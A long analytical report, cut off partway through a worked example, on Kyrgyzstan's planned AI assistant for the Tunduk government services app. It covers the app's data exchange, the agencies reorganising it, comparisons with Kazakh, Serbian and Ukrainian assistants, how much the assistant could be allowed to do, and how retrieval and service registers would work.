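# Kyrgyzstan's AI assistant for the Tunduk government services app

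## The announcement and the Tunduk system

People in Kyrgyzstan use the Tunduk mobile app to hold digital versions of their documents and use government services. In November 2026 Kyzmat, the state institution that develops the app, announced an AI assistant for it. The assistant is meant to tell citizens which government services are available and which documents they need. Kyzmat also plans AI assistants for other sectors.

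Until recently, people got that kind of advice from clerks at public service centres, the state offices where citizens apply for documents and services in person. A clerk there can look through someone's papers and name the missing one. *How Digital Public Services Are Changing Daily Life in Central Asia* (Olzhbaekova, 2026) describes how Kazakhstan, Uzbekistan and Kyrgyzstan went from queues at these centres to passports in mobile apps within a few years. The apps did not replace the clerks' advice, and a working assistant would restore some of it.

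Eight searches in English, Russian and Kyrgyz did not find Kyzmat's original statement. That leaves open the day of the announcement, who spoke for Kyzmat, whether they gave a launch date and how they worded the plan for other sectors. It also leaves open whether the assistant has come out since. (The names do not help: *kyzmat* is the ordinary Kyrgyz word for "service", and *tündük* can mean "north".)

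The latest Kyzmat statement about the app that turned up dates from a few weeks before the announcement. Kabar's *"Түндүк" тиркемесин колдонуу* (2026), an item from the state news agency dated 23 October, carries Kyzmat's notice of sessions at the state universities in Talas, Naryn and Issyk-Kul. People could learn there to use public service centre services through the app, with specialists to advise them and help them try it. The item does not mention an assistant. Holding these sessions in person suggests that Kyzmat knew many users could not navigate the app alone.

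Anyone building or evaluating the assistant will want more from the statement than a date. Kyzmat may have covered any of the following points in it, so none can be called undisclosed until someone has read the statement.

One is the language model, which composes the answers. A domestic candidate exists, at least as a project. In Kabar's undated *Kyrgyzstan launches AI supercluster, creates its own language model*, a government minister describes a Kyrgyz Multilingual Foundation Model meant to understand the Kyrgyz language and the country's culture and traditions. The minister also mentions preparing AI assistants for government services and an "AI in every sector" programme for medicine, education and agriculture. Those may be the other sectors Kyzmat has in mind, but nothing found so far links the two plans.

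Hosting is another detail to look for. Akchabar, a Kyrgyz financial news site, reports that the state already operates a government cloud called G-Cloud, which would be the natural place to host the assistant. If Kyzmat instead rents a commercial model over the internet, citizens' questions will leave that cloud. The choice also affects the cost, because whoever runs a language model pays for computing on every question as well as for the initial build. Two other details to look for are whether Kyzmat writes the software around the model itself or buys it from a supplier, and which languages the assistant handles well. Kyrgyz is the state language and Russian the official one, so an assistant that handles only one of them well will fail a large part of the public.

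Access to personal records matters most. An assistant can explain published rules without knowing anything about the person asking. To warn a user that their passport is about to expire, however, it has to read that user's records, and the Digital Code, Kyrgyzstan's general law on digital data and services, then applies.

### Three things called Tunduk

A *tündük* is the wooden ring at the crown of a yurt, where the roof poles meet. The Kyrgyz state has named an app, a data network and a company after it, and news reports often call any of them just "Tunduk".

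The app is the part of Tunduk that citizens see, and it covers a wide mix of services. In the first days of October 2026, Kabar ran headlines about using it to return tickets for the opening of the Bishkek Arena and to look up information about livestock. For many certificates, the app has become the default. Akchabar's *Kyrgyzstan will start the transition to digitalisation of public services* (2025) reports that state offices were to stop issuing paper certificates that people could get in the app, from 14 April 2025 in Bishkek and Osh and from 1 May in the rest of the country. The rule makes exceptions for some groups, including people over 50 and socially vulnerable citizens. The correct answer to "can I get this on paper?" has therefore depended on the asker's age and circumstances and, for a few weeks that spring, on their location.

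The Tunduk exchange system is the data network behind the app, and state bodies and companies use it to request records from one another. Each agency keeps its own records instead of storing them in a central database. The system runs on X-Road, open-source software that Estonia first developed for its own government. Citizens do not log in to the exchange system. Akchabar reports that the state is modernising it.

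The Tunduk company is an open joint stock company that has operated the exchange system and other state digital platforms. In August 2026 the president recommended liquidating it and transferring its work to Kyzmat.

### One request, from the phone to the register and back

On 7 October 2026 the Tunduk company announced a service in the app that gives users information about their own registered vehicles (Kabar, *"Түндүк" тиркемесинде автоунаага байланышкан жаңы кызмат пайда болду*, 2026). The path below is the standard X-Road path for a user who needs official proof of owning a car, though the Kyrgyz installation may differ in its details.

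The app connects to the exchange system through its own server, not directly from the phone. When the user signs in and taps the service, the app sends the request to this server, which identifies the user from the sign-in. The server writes a message with the name of the required data service and the user's identification number, then passes it to a gateway, known in X-Road as a security server. The gateway finds the address of the agency that keeps the vehicle register, signs the message with the key of the organisation behind the app, and sends it over an encrypted connection.

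The agency's own security server makes two checks before a request reaches the register. It verifies the signature to confirm which organisation is asking, then consults the agency's list of access rights. The agency grants these rights separately for each service, so permission to look up vehicle ownership does not allow an organisation to look up anything else. If both checks succeed, the agency's software finds the car and sends a reply, signed on the agency's behalf, back along the same route. The app's server turns the reply into the document on the screen. Both security servers keep time-stamped logs of the traffic, so neither side can easily deny later what it asked or answered.

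X-Road's central server distributes only a directory that lists the members, the addresses of their gateways, and the certificate issuers to trust. The records do not pass through it.

An assistant's answers are only as current as the data it uses. On 9 October 2026, Kabar warned in a headline that updated pensions might appear in Tunduk with a delay. An assistant reading the same data during such a delay would have given the old amount as if it were current.

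X-Road identifies organisations and their systems, so if the assistant used the app's existing access, the agency's log could look the same whether a person tapped a button to request a record or a language model initiated the request. X-Road lets one member register several subsystems with separate access rights. General engineering practice would be to give the assistant its own subsystem, which would distinguish its requests from the app's. Without the missing statement, it is also unclear whether Kyzmat intends to do this.

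The assistant first needs information on which form and fee each service requires. The exchange system, which was designed to carry records about people, cars and land, does not supply this. Somebody has to write it down and keep it current before any assistant can provide it.

The app must verify a user's identity before they can look up a certificate. Filing an application can also require an electronic signature, the digital equivalent of signing by hand. The signer holds a secret key. Software computes a short digest of the document and signs it with the key, and anyone with the matching public key can then check that the document has not changed since. A digital certificate from a trusted issuer ties the key to a named person. The mathematics is rarely the weak point, and it is harder to make sure the key goes to the right person.

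On 12 October 2026, an interdepartmental commission under Adylbek Kasymaliev, who chairs the Cabinet of Ministers, ordered work on letting people obtain an electronic signature remotely through face identification, according to Kabar's *Мамлекеттик кызматтарды санариптештирүү уланууда* (2026). If this succeeds, someone could go from a first question to a signed application without visiting a public service centre, and the whole process would depend on a face check done by a phone.

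### Kyzmat and the company it is absorbing

Kyzmat belongs to the Presidential Affairs Office, and its role in the app dates mainly from 2025. On 17 March 2025, the president signed Decree No. 91 on digital transformation in public administration. Two weeks later, the head of the Presidential Affairs Office, Kanybek Tumanbayev, announced "global changes" to the app on the president's orders and promised that it would be the most advanced service for citizens within a year, according to Akchabar's *Tunduk app will undergo global changes* (2025). Kyzmat became the main developer of the updated app, while the Tunduk company still ran the exchange system.

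The work of Tunduk and Kyzmat had always overlapped. In August 2026 the president's press service said that both were developing, modernising and maintaining information systems for state bodies, local governments and public enterprises, and that this duplicated work and scattered resources. K-News' *Указом президента ликвидируется «Тундук», его функции и активы передаются ГУ «Кызмат»* (2026) reports this explanation and Decree No. 299 of 26 August, in which President Sadyr Japarov recommends that the Presidential Affairs Office liquidate Tunduk and transfer its functions, money, equipment and intangible assets to Kyzmat. The Office is also to determine how many of Tunduk's employees Kyzmat should take on.

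Decree No. 299 also amends a clause of Decree No. 91 that had named the company and another body as "sole suppliers" to the state. It removes the company and changes the wording to the singular, which presumably leaves Kyzmat as the only supplier. K-News prints the amendment without the original clause, so Decree No. 91 itself needs to be checked for what the monopoly covers. That could settle whether Kyzmat has to build the assistant itself.

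The press service told users to expect no change in the app, but the handover will take time to complete after the decree. Six weeks after the decree, the Tunduk company was still making announcements, including one about the new vehicle service. Later in October, Kyzmat spoke about the app's services in the regions. A developer who needs a contact for the exchange system during these months should ask both organizations and get the answer in writing.

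Once the transfer is complete, Kyzmat will develop the app, run the network that supplies its data and provide the assistant that explains it. This should make technical coordination easier, but it also removes an outside party that might have noticed the assistant's errors.

It is less clear who sets digital policy than who builds the systems. No source found so far names a single body with the final word, and the fact that Kyzmat made the announcement does not mean it has that authority. The president reorganises the field by decree, and the Presidential Affairs Office supervises Kyzmat. Kasymaliev's commission assigns specific tasks, such as the one on electronic signatures. The minister whom Kabar quotes speaks for the national AI programme, which includes a planned centre for AI ethics and certification. If that centre opens, it would be an obvious candidate to examine the assistant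 before release.

### Counting users and services

No current, dated figures were found for the number of Tunduk app users, services in the app, or organisations on the exchange system. These figures determine how many questions the assistant will have to handle and how many services it must know about, and they are easy to confuse with one another.

Kazakhstan shows how far transaction counts can exceed user counts. The country's eGov Mobile app had more than 11 million users in August 2025, according to eGov.kz's *New version of the eGov Mobile application is now available* (2025). The gateway through which state systems exchange data carried more than 19 billion transactions in a year, according to PrimeMinister.kz's *All State Bodies of Kazakhstan Transferred to Unified QazTech Development Platform*. That is about 1,700 transactions per app user, though the two figures may not cover the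 same period. Hardly anyone makes that many requests to the state in a year, so most of this traffic must be software querying software.

The same caution applies to the word "service". Registering a change of address is a citizen service, while a lookup that identifies a car's owner for another agency's computer is a data service. A single citizen service may use several data services or none. An official's count of Tunduk services is therefore unclear unless the official specifies which kind was counted, and only citizen services belong in a total for the assistant. The number of people who opened the app in the past month is a better measure of users than total registrations, which include people who have stopped using it.

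### What kind of assistant

A language model is a program, trained on large amounts of text, that answers questions asked in ordinary words. During training, it repeatedly predicts the next fragment of a text, and each error leads to small adjustments in a very large set of internal numbers. Further training on good and bad replies makes it useful for answering questions. It writes a reply one fragment at a time, choosing each to fit the question and the words already written. This basic procedure does not include looking up a price list or a regulation. A model trained on thousands of pages about passports may therefore give the right list of documents, the list from two years ago, or one that applies in Kazakhstan, and all of these will read equally well. For this reason, builders of government assistants usually supply the relevant official text along with the question, though even then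 a fluent answer is not necessarily right.

Whether the assistant only advises or also acts for the user is a separate decision. An advisory assistant explains services and documents but files nothing, while a transactional one also prepares or submits the application. Kyzmat's assistant, as announced, is advisory. The eGov AI that Kazakhstan placed beside the search bar of its app in August 2025 is also advisory, but the later-reported eGov GPT can select and process services on its own, according to PrimeMinister.kz. Serbia offers the closest match in timing and purpose. Its eUprava app gained an assistant in November 2026 that answers questions about electronic services, the documents they require and how to apply, as reported in *Mobilna aplikacija eUprava dobila digitalnog asistenta zasnovanog na veštačkoj inteligenciji* (2026). The Serbian government's IT office calls this a first phase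 and plans to move to a transactional model. An advisory assistant for the Tunduk app could still use a user's records. AiSalyk, the Kyrgyz state's tax assistant, can take a business's own tax data into account when it gives advice, according to K-News' *В Кыргызстане запустили AiSalyk* (2026).

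## Deciding how much the assistant may do

Four levels are enough for planning how much the assistant may do. At the first, it finds the right service. At the second, it lists the documents for that service. At the third, it adapts the list to the user's own records, and at the fourth, it prepares or submits the application. The first three levels are advisory, and the fourth is transactional. The table is an engineer's breakdown, not an official one.

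| Level | Data | Permissions | What the user saves | What a mistake costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Find the service | Names and plain descriptions of services in Kyrgyz and Russian | None, not even a sign-in | Searching through menus, going to the wrong office | Usually minutes |
| 2. List the documents | The service register, the official dated record of each service's conditions, documents, fee and deadline | None | A second trip with the missing paper | A wasted trip, a needless fee or a missed deadline |
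| 3. Adapt the list | The register plus facts about the user | For records: a sign-in, a legal basis and access rights from each agency | Working out which exceptions apply | As at level 2, plus possible exposure of private data |
| 4. Prepare or submit | All of the above plus the fields and rules of the form | Write access to the agency's system, the user's signature, sometimes a payment | Filling in the form and often the visit | A wrong application in the user's name, which an office may have to undo |

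### What changes from one level to the next

Users can catch most mistakes at the first level. Someone who wants to register a new address but lands on the page for registering a house will see the wrong title and try again. The serious mistake is telling users that a service doesn't exist when it does, because a person who could have claimed a benefit then has no reason to ask again.

A wrong document list is harder to catch, because the user finds out only when a clerk looks through the papers. But people already turn up with papers missing, so the assistant should be judged against the current number of wasted trips. Suppose 200 of every 1,000 applicants now arrive without a document they need. If all 1,000 follow an assistant that misleads 50 of them, wasted trips fall to 50. If it misleads 250, the public would have been better off without it. These numbers are invented, but Kyzmat could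 get the real current figure cheaply by having public service centres count the people they turn away for missing papers for a few weeks before launch.

At the third level, the assistant needs information about the person, which it can read from state records or ask for. Kazakhstan's eGov Mobile app already asks users for it, without a language model. According to eGov.kz, the August 2025 version has a catalogue of life situations, such as registering with a clinic or getting a driving licence. Each has a short survey, and the user's answers determine the instructions. A user whose problem remains unsolved can retake the survey and get an alternative.

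The assistant could apply the Kyrgyz paper-certificate exception for people over 50 by fetching the user's date of birth through the Tunduk exchange system. It could instead ask "Are you over 50?", which requires no access to any register and lets the user know what the assistant has assumed. Fetching records is worthwhile when users don't know the answer themselves (few remember the exact day their passport expires) or when a service has so many conditions that answering questions about them would amount to filling out a form.

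Access to records can also shorten the list of documents a citizen must bring. Kazakhstan's social support platform has operated in all 20 regions since June 2026. A citizen submits one application and the system gets the supporting information from state databases, according to the Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *AI Increases Objectivity and Speed in Provision of Social Services*. Where the rules allow this, a citizen may not need to bring any papers, and an assistant that gives the old list will send people to collect documents the state already has.

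The fourth level covers both filling in a form and submitting it. If the assistant only fills in the form, the user can still read and correct it. Once the form is submitted, an office acts on it, and reversing a mistake may take a second application. The user should therefore see every field before signing, and the assistant should never hold the signing key.

The hard part of working at this level is linking the user's phone to a verified person, and a language model doesn't help with that. Kazakhstan has a Telegram bot that issues certificates, including one on criminal records, to people who have registered on the government portal and linked their phone, according to eGov.kz. A menu of fixed commands is enough to handle these requests.

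None of the four levels allows the assistant to decide an application. Kazakhstan planned to introduce an AI system from October 2026 that would draft a decision on each social assistance payment and leave the final decision to the local government body. *AI E-Government in Kazakhstan Expands Into Jobs and Benefits* (Pokidaev, 2026) distinguishes a chatbot's error in suggesting a service from an algorithm's error about who qualifies for a benefit. A builder should make the same distinction. The assistant may tell a user that a benefit exists and what its conditions are, but it should not say "you qualify", because that decision belongs to an official.

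### Where the announced assistant stands

Kyzmat's description covers the first two levels, though the part about documents is ambiguous. It could mean the documents a service requires of everybody, or the ones this user still has to find. The second reading would put the assistant at level three. Nothing in the description puts it at level four.

Once the assistant is released, an evaluator can determine in an afternoon whether it reads users' records. Two volunteers who differ in some relevant way, such as one aged 30 and one aged 60, sign in to their own accounts and ask the same question in the same words. Each volunteer should ask several times, because language models vary their wording from one reply to the next. The assistant is reading records if the substance of its answers differs consistently between the two accounts and it never asked about age.

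### Kazakhstan's move from advice to transactions

Kazakhstan first moved from giving information to handling transactions with its government website, the eGov portal, which started in 2006 as a reference resource. According to eGov.kz's *Digitalization of Kazakhstan*, the portal later added electronic services, then online payments, then services that bundle several procedures around one life event. The country's AI assistants went from advice to transactions in about eight months.

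The eGov AI of August 2025 explained in plain language which steps to take and could link the user directly to the relevant service in the app. It worked at the first two levels, and the user did everything else on the app's ordinary screens.

Kazakhstan's digital ministry at one stage planned to build 50 AI agents with other state bodies by the end of 2026, to help about 7 million citizens, according to Astana Hub, the state-backed technology park. By January 2026 the ministry was focusing on a single platform, AlemGPT. El.kz's *AI for public services* (2026) says the platform aims to bring services together in one conversation, so that people no longer have to search through dozens of sections and platforms. Tengrinews' *All public services to be moved to AlemGPT in Kazakhstan* reports on a slide in which the user describes a situation and the system then suggests services and helps with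 the application. A month later the ministry went further, saying in a written reply reported in El.kz's *AlemGPT and national language models* (2026) that AlemGPT would accompany a citizen through every stage of a service and work directly with government information systems.

AlemGPT looks like the forerunner of eGov GPT, or possibly the same system under an earlier name. GOV.KZ's *NVIDIA Founder and CEO Visits Astana for the First Time* (2026) reports that the ministry still used the name alem.gpt in October 2026, for the assistant in a model self-service centre that it showed to the head of the chipmaker Nvidia.

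Kazakhstan launched eGov GPT in April 2026. Zhaslan Madiyev, the responsible minister, said citizens previously had to work out for themselves which agency to approach, which form to fill in and which certificates to collect. Now they can write "I need to register my address" or "my child starts school this year". *Незримый ассистент* (Tastanova, 2026) reports that the assistant then identifies the service, prepares the application and sees it through to a result.

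People in Kazakhstan can reach the assistant on terminals as well as online. The country is converting its public service centres into digital offices, where self-service takes up 70 percent of the floor and consultants work in a fifth of it. Ahn (2026) reports in *Kazakhstan Should Test eGov GPT in Kazakh and Russian* that nine were open by 17 November 2026. Users who get stuck in these offices can ask staff for help. Someone using the Tunduk app at home in a village will have no staff nearby, so Kazakhstan's results may not carry over to Kyrgyzstan.

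### What the usage figures mean

On 11 August 2026 Madiyev told the government that eGov GPT offered 50 services, which accounted for about 30 percent of citizens' requests. The target was 70 percent by the end of the year. *eGov GPT Expansion Advances Kazakhstan's Digital Government Push* (Abuova, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov ordered the number of services raised to 150 by the same date.

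The count has barely moved since then. Astana TV's *Жыл соңына дейін eGov GPT арқылы 150-ге жуық қызмет қолжетімді болады* (2026) reports that on 6 October Madiyev gave it as 51, with 150 still promised by the end of the year. On 30 November Ahn put it at about 50. The ministry would therefore have to add roughly 100 services in December, twice as many as it has released since April. It may have been preparing them in parallel and may release them in one batch. Until that happens, Kyzmat would be unwise to base its plans on the target's pace.

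The 30 percent measures how much demand the assistant could serve. A service counts towards it from the day the assistant offers it, even if every single applicant goes on using the old form. It is also unclear what the percentage is a share of. On 26 August Madiyev's deputy, Rostislav Konyashkin, said that the ten most popular services account for 79 to 80 percent of all citizen traffic, according to Birbayeva (2026), in *Kazakhstan Makes 50 Government Services Available Through eGov GPT*. If the 50 services in eGov GPT really are the most popular ones, they include those ten, and their share should be at least 79 percent. Either "traffic" and "requests" are different things or the 50 leave out some of the biggest services. (In October Madiyev also changed the forecast, from 70 percent of requests to 80 percent of traffic.)

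The usage figure is also unclear. PrimeMinister.kz reports that people used eGov GPT more than 150,000 times in about its first four months. Another official report of the same meeting, the Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Year of Digitalization and AI, Implementation of the Digital Qazaqstan Strategy*, gives the figure as more than 150,000 citizens. These are different measures, since one person can use the assistant several times.

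On either reading, the number of uses doesn't measure completed services. Someone may ask a question and leave satisfied, give up halfway, or try three times before the assistant understands them, which adds three to the total. Birbayeva also gives a more relevant figure, that eGov GPT had delivered more than 20,000 services by the time of an earlier announcement, which the article doesn't date. That is about one service for every seven or eight of the 150,000 uses, though the ratio is rough because the two counts may come from different weeks. It is also not a success rate, because nobody has published how many of the uses were attempts to apply for something.

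Even 20,000 is a small share of the total. GOV.KZ's *2025 results* reports that Kazakhstan's citizens received more than 51.5 million services online in 2025, or an average of about 17 million every four months. On that basis, about 0.1% went through eGov GPT and the rest through ordinary screens and forms.

Visits to Kazakhstan's service centres fell 30 percent in the first half of 2026. The eGov GPT assistant existed for at most three of those six months and handled far too few cases to account for the fall. According to PrimeMinister.kz, visits fell because popular services, including vehicle and residence registration, went online.

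Kyzmat could avoid most of this confusion if, from the first day, it separately logged conversations opened, services correctly identified, links followed, applications submitted and applications accepted. An advisory assistant produces only the first three counts itself, but the app can supply the other two if it records that the user came from the assistant. These counts would not measure whether the answers were right. The accuracy figures found for Kazakhstan cover earlier assistants, and Ahn calls for a proper test of eGov GPT in both languages.

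### Two Ukrainian designs

Ukraine has government assistants at both ends of the scale. Diia.AI, which the digital ministry opened for public testing on the Diia services portal in September 2025, provides services in the chat itself. It began with an income certificate, a sensible first choice because issuing one does not change the applicant's legal position. No account found from late 2026 gives its current number of services or users, so it is useful here as an example of a design rather than as evidence of results.

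Far more detail is available on Lexa, the assistant Ukraine's Justice Ministry put on its website in November 2026. Lexa covers 176 of the ministry's services, from registering a birth to inheritance and property rights. A user describes a request and gets step-by-step instructions, a list of documents and links to the official forms and registers. Lexa answers from texts the ministry's specialists prepared and has no access to outside sources. It asks for no personal data and does not analyse individual legal situations, according to Компьютерное Обозрение's *AI-асистентка Мін’юсту надає інформацію про 176 державних послуг* (2026).

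That makes Lexa almost entirely a level-two assistant, and the closest available model for what Kyzmat has described. One ministry released 176 services at once, while Kazakhstan's transactional assistant has stayed near 50 for the whole state. Lexa had a slight advantage, since a single ministry controls all its own texts and the official descriptions already existed. But an engineer would still expect a gap, because adding a service at level two only requires someone to write and check a page, while level four requires them to connect an agency's system, test the form and arrange for signatures.

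Lexa does not analyse individual situations, a limit that is easiest to see with inheritance. The papers an heir needs can depend on whether there was a will and how the heir was related to the deceased. Lexa can only set out the possible cases and leave the user to work out which one applies, which is the most difficult part. The limit makes no difference for services whose documents hardly vary from one person to the next. The Justice Ministry openly accepted it, and says Lexa gives no advice on which people could base legally significant decisions.

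### Whether to start with advice

Early mistakes will do less harm if the assistant starts by giving advice. A wrong document list can waste someone's day, but that is less serious than registering them at the wrong address. Advice also requires no new access to personal records while Kyzmat is still absorbing the Tunduk company. Nearly all of the work can be reused later, because an assistant that carries out transactions needs the same service register.

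However, an advisory assistant gives its builders poor feedback. When an assistant files applications, its builders can see which ones the agency accepts or refuses, and the refusals can help them find mistakes. When it only tells users which documents to bring, nobody learns what happened at the counter, so a wrong list can stay in use for months. Kyzmat could recover some of this information by adding one box to the clerk's screen for recording when an applicant with the wrong papers had followed the assistant's advice.

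A more basic objection is that advice saves people little work. Someone renewing a passport for the third time knows what to bring, and others can often find the list on a web page, which won't make up a required document as an AI assistant might. They still have to fill in the form and perhaps travel. Pokidaev makes a similar point about the first wave of digital services in Kazakhstan, which moved form-filling from the service centre to the citizen's home. The new model is supposed to take over part of the work.

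The strength of this objection depends on where people get stuck. A web page helps people who know the name of the service they need, but many know only that they have moved house or that their father has died. Kyzmat's help sessions at regional universities suggest that finding the right service is a real obstacle in Kyrgyzstan. Faster filing also doesn't always bring a faster result. In Kazakhstan, about 3,000 applications to utility companies for network connections and technical conditions had been waiting more than three months, against a standard of five working days, according to PrimeMinister.kz. Using an assistant to prepare those applications faster would only have lengthened the queue.

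On balance, it is better to start with an assistant that only advises, provided each answer ends with a link that opens the right service in the Tunduk app, as eGov AI's answers could in Kazakhstan. For services that already work in the app, the link gives the user much of what a transactional assistant would, while ordinary software with fixed rules does the filing. Where the list of required documents varies from person to person, the assistant can ask two or three questions before it asks for anyone's records. The case for advice is weakest for long forms that people often get wrong. Filling in those forms with the user could help more than advice alone, so those are the services to prepare for level four.

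### When a service should move up a level

Kyzmat can move services between levels one at a time, keeping one at level two and another at level four, and each service should qualify for its level separately. The conditions below are general engineering practice, as no conditions published by Kyzmat were found.

The assistant should list the documents for a service only if the responsible body has approved a dated entry in the service register and a named official has the job of updating it. Otherwise, the assistant should stop at level one and link to the office in charge.

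Reading a user's records requires further conditions. The agency that holds the records has to grant access for this particular use, and the data must be fresh enough for the question. A pension record that is a few days out of date is good enough to confirm that somebody is a pensioner, but not to tell them this month's amount. The user should also see which facts the assistant relied on ("your passport expires on 3 March") so that they can object. Finally, reading records should give measurably better results than asking the user. If two questions give the right list as often as the records do, the service can stay with the questions.

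Level four should come last, and only for services that already work online from start to finish without an assistant. Kazakhstan rebuilt its service for enrolling children in first grade on a new platform. By August, the platform had processed more than 365,000 applications and was in its second month without a failure, according to PrimeMinister.kz. An assistant can be added to a service that reliable. If the ordinary form loses applications, an assistant will lose them too, and users will find it harder to trace them.

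The other conditions for level four concern the process around the form. Fixed rules should decide the outcome, without an official's discretion. The user should review the finished application, sign it in person, and be able to withdraw or correct it before it takes effect. The agency has to report back whether it accepted the application. A member of staff must also be able to take over a case that has gone wrong and see the conversation.

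Under these conditions, certificates are the first candidates because the assistant requests a record without changing it. Bektenov cited the criminal record certificate as a model when he asked for a list of services that Kazakhstan could make instant. A change of address would come later because, although the rules are mostly fixed, a mistake alters an official record. Benefits that depend on an assessment of a family's circumstances should stay at the advisory levels, with an official deciding.

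Every move should be easy to reverse. If parliament changes the rules for a service or its refusals start to rise, Kyzmat should be able to return that service to advice only the same day and leave the others running.

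## Giving the right service and the right documents

No source found so far describes how Kyzmat's assistant produces its answers. An engineer would normally design an advisory assistant to follow a fixed sequence. It would first interpret the request, ask for any facts it lacks and find the service in the service register. It would then retrieve the current rule, write the answer, show the rule's source and date, and link to the service in the Tunduk app.

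The closest domestic precedent is the State Tax Service's AiSalyk chatbot. In September 2026, Kabar reported that the service had launched it together with Salyk Kenesh, a database of tax orders and regulations that also records how long provisions stay in force. In November the tax service showed journalists the chatbot answering questions about registering as a sole trader and about tax breaks for the sewing industry. Its answers link to the relevant provisions of the law, according to Abdyrazakova (2026) in Vecherny Bishkek. Neither report mentions whether the chatbot uses the database. It should, because without validity dates it could link to a provision that no longer applies.

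### The service register

Kyrgyzstan already has most of a service register, but it is spread across several documents. Law No. 139 on state and municipal services sets out how the state creates registers and standards of services, according to FAOLEX, the UN Food and Agriculture Organization's legal database. The Cabinet of Ministers lists services in a Unified Register. Each service also has an administrative procedure for the staff who provide it and a standard that sets out the conditions, documents and time limits.

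Property certificates, for example, fall under entry 39 of the Unified Register, "issuing data on real estate". The state land agency drew up the standard for that entry in 2025, and it has 18 numbered items. Item 12 lists the documents an applicant needs. Item 13 requires a fee but doesn't give the amount, because the agency sets it in a separate order agreed with the antimonopoly authority. An assistant therefore could not get the fee from the standard alone.

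Kyzmat would need to join these pieces into one record per service and add several things that the official texts lack:

- the everyday names people use for the service in Kyrgyz and Russian
- other services that people confuse with it
- a link to the right screen in the app
- the dates when the rule starts and stops applying
- the date of the last check, and the official who made it

The record also needs separate document lists for the app and the counter. Under item 12 of the same standard, an applicant at the land agency's counter hands in an application form, a payment receipt and an identity document. Item 15 covers online requests through the state services portal, where people identify themselves with a cloud-based electronic signature or biometric passport data and pay through the Tunduk payment gateway. An assistant that retrieves only item 12 will tell app users to fill in a paper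 form.

### How retrieval ranks passages

Retrieval means looking up relevant official text and giving it to the language model before it answers. Software first splits the official texts into passages. A separate model turns each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages about similar things get similar lists. The same model turns the user's question into a list, and the software ranks the passages by how closely their lists match the question's.

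The usual measure of the match is cosine similarity. The software multiplies the two lists number by number, adds up the results, and divides by the product of the two lists' lengths (a list's length here is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers). For lists without negative numbers, the score runs from 0 for nothing in common to 1 for a perfect match.

Real lists contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, none with a clear meaning of its own. This made-up example uses only three, which record in order whether a text concerns address registration, children and certificates. "How do I get a certificate of where my daughter is registered?" concerns all three, so it becomes (1, 1, 1). "I need a registration certificate" doesn't mention children, so it becomes (1, 0, 1).

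| Passage | Its numbers | Score, first question | Score, second question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate of a child's place of registration | 1, 1, 1 | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| Certificate of how many people are registered at an address | 1, 0, 1 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| Certificate of a child's property ownership | 0, 1, 1 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| Kazakhstan's rules on registering children | 1, 1, 0 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| How to register at an address | 1, 0, 0 | 0.58 | 0.71 |

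The property certificate shares two of its numbers with the first question, so its score is 2 ÷ (√2 × √3), or 0.82. A parent who mentions the daughter gets the right passage first. If the same parent writes only "registration certificate", a different certificate ranks first. The assistant then has to ask who the certificate is for, because the question lacks the fact that separates the two certificates and a better ranking method would not supply it.

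The table includes Kazakhstan's rules because a web search for the Kyrgyz certificate returned eGov.kz's *Registration of children from 14 to 16 years of age*. In the English version of that page, one sentence exempts children under 14 from registration and the next appears to require them to register, probably because a translator dropped a "not". A language model given this passage would have an unclear statement of the wrong country's rule.

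None of the three numbers accounts for dates, so an expired version of the right passage would also score 1.00. In real lists, scores would barely separate two versions of a regulation, since they share most of their wording. Kyrgyzstan's property registration rules are a good test. Government Resolution No. 49 approved one set in February 2011, and its text is still online. The current rules date from 6 October 2025, and their Russian title differs from the old one only in having a comma in place of "and". The land agency's standard cites the 2025 rules, so the 2011 set has probably lapsed, though somebody should confirm that before deleting it. A third candidate is Government Resolution No. 301 from November 2010, which approved a regulation on issuing real-estate data, the subject of the property certificate. Retrieval could return any of these for a question about property records, and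 their scores would not show which one applies.

To fix this, the software should discard passages from other countries, rules that are not currently in force and texts about a different service before ranking the rest. If nothing remains, the assistant should say that it has no current rule. Each passage also needs the service's name and dates attached. Otherwise, a passage containing only item 13 of the property standard would show that "the service" costs money, but not which service it is.

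Similarity search is most useful for matching the user's words to a service. Once the assistant has identified the service, it can read the documents from that service's record and hardly needs to search.

### Three designs

The oldest design is a fixed decision tree. The user picks from a menu, answers a few set questions and gets a prewritten text. eGov.kz's *Obtaining services through Telegram-bot* describes Kazakhstan's bot, which comes close to this design with its predefined commands. A decision tree costs almost nothing to run, officials can read every possible answer before release, and the same choices always lead to the same text.

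A tree's weakness is that people must find their own way through it, even if they do not know the name of the service they need. Trees also grow quickly, since ten yes-or-no questions can produce 1,024 combinations of answers. Most of these lead to the same few texts, but someone still has to check this.

A language model with retrieval lets people describe their situation in their own words. It can handle a question about two services at once, or explain what "a document confirming the representative's authority" means. Decision trees don't do this well. However, the model composes each answer on the spot, so officials cannot read it in advance. The model may combine the fee from one passage with the conditions from another, or leave out an exception when shortening an answer.

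In the third design, the language model reads the question and picks an answer from a list that officials have approved, instead of writing its own. Ordinary software then displays the text. A telephone robot in Kazakhstan, reached by dialling 1414, is similar from the user's point of view. gov4c.kz's *The list of public services* names the services, including passports, residence registration and driving licences, for which the robot can give a list of documents. The page does not describe how the robot works, so it illustrates only the fixed range of answers.

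An assistant that only chooses among approved answers cannot invent a document, but it can choose the wrong answer. Without a "none of these" option, it will choose the nearest text when a question has no approved answer. Officials would also have to write 1,200 texts and keep them current if 200 services each needed three variants in two languages.

Approved answers are more useful for documents and fees than for explanations. There is little to gain from having a model reword "identity document and payment receipt", and one dropped item can mean a wasted trip. An agency can also vouch for text it has read, which it cannot do for text a model has not yet written. For the explanatory parts of an answer, it is fair to object that approval is becoming less necessary, since current language models copy a short, clear list faithfully most of the time, and that an approved answer will still be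 wrong if the list is wrong.

Kyzmat can combine several designs in one assistant. The best arrangement is probably for a language model to interpret the request and propose a service, and for a short decision tree to ask the questions that service requires. Software would then display the list of required documents, the fee and the deadline straight from the register. The language model could answer follow-up questions using retrieval, as long as the official list stays on the screen unchanged.

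### A certificate of a child's place of registration

Suppose a mother needs proof of where her nine-year-old daughter is registered. She writes to the assistant in Russian, «мне нужна прописка для дочки», roughly "I need a propiska for my daughter".

*Propiska* is the everyday word for address registration. Akchabar's *The Ministry of Digital Development has expanded the list of services* (2024) uses it for the registration that the child's certificate proves. When the mother uses the word, she may want to register her daughter at an address or to get a certificate showing where the girl is already registered.

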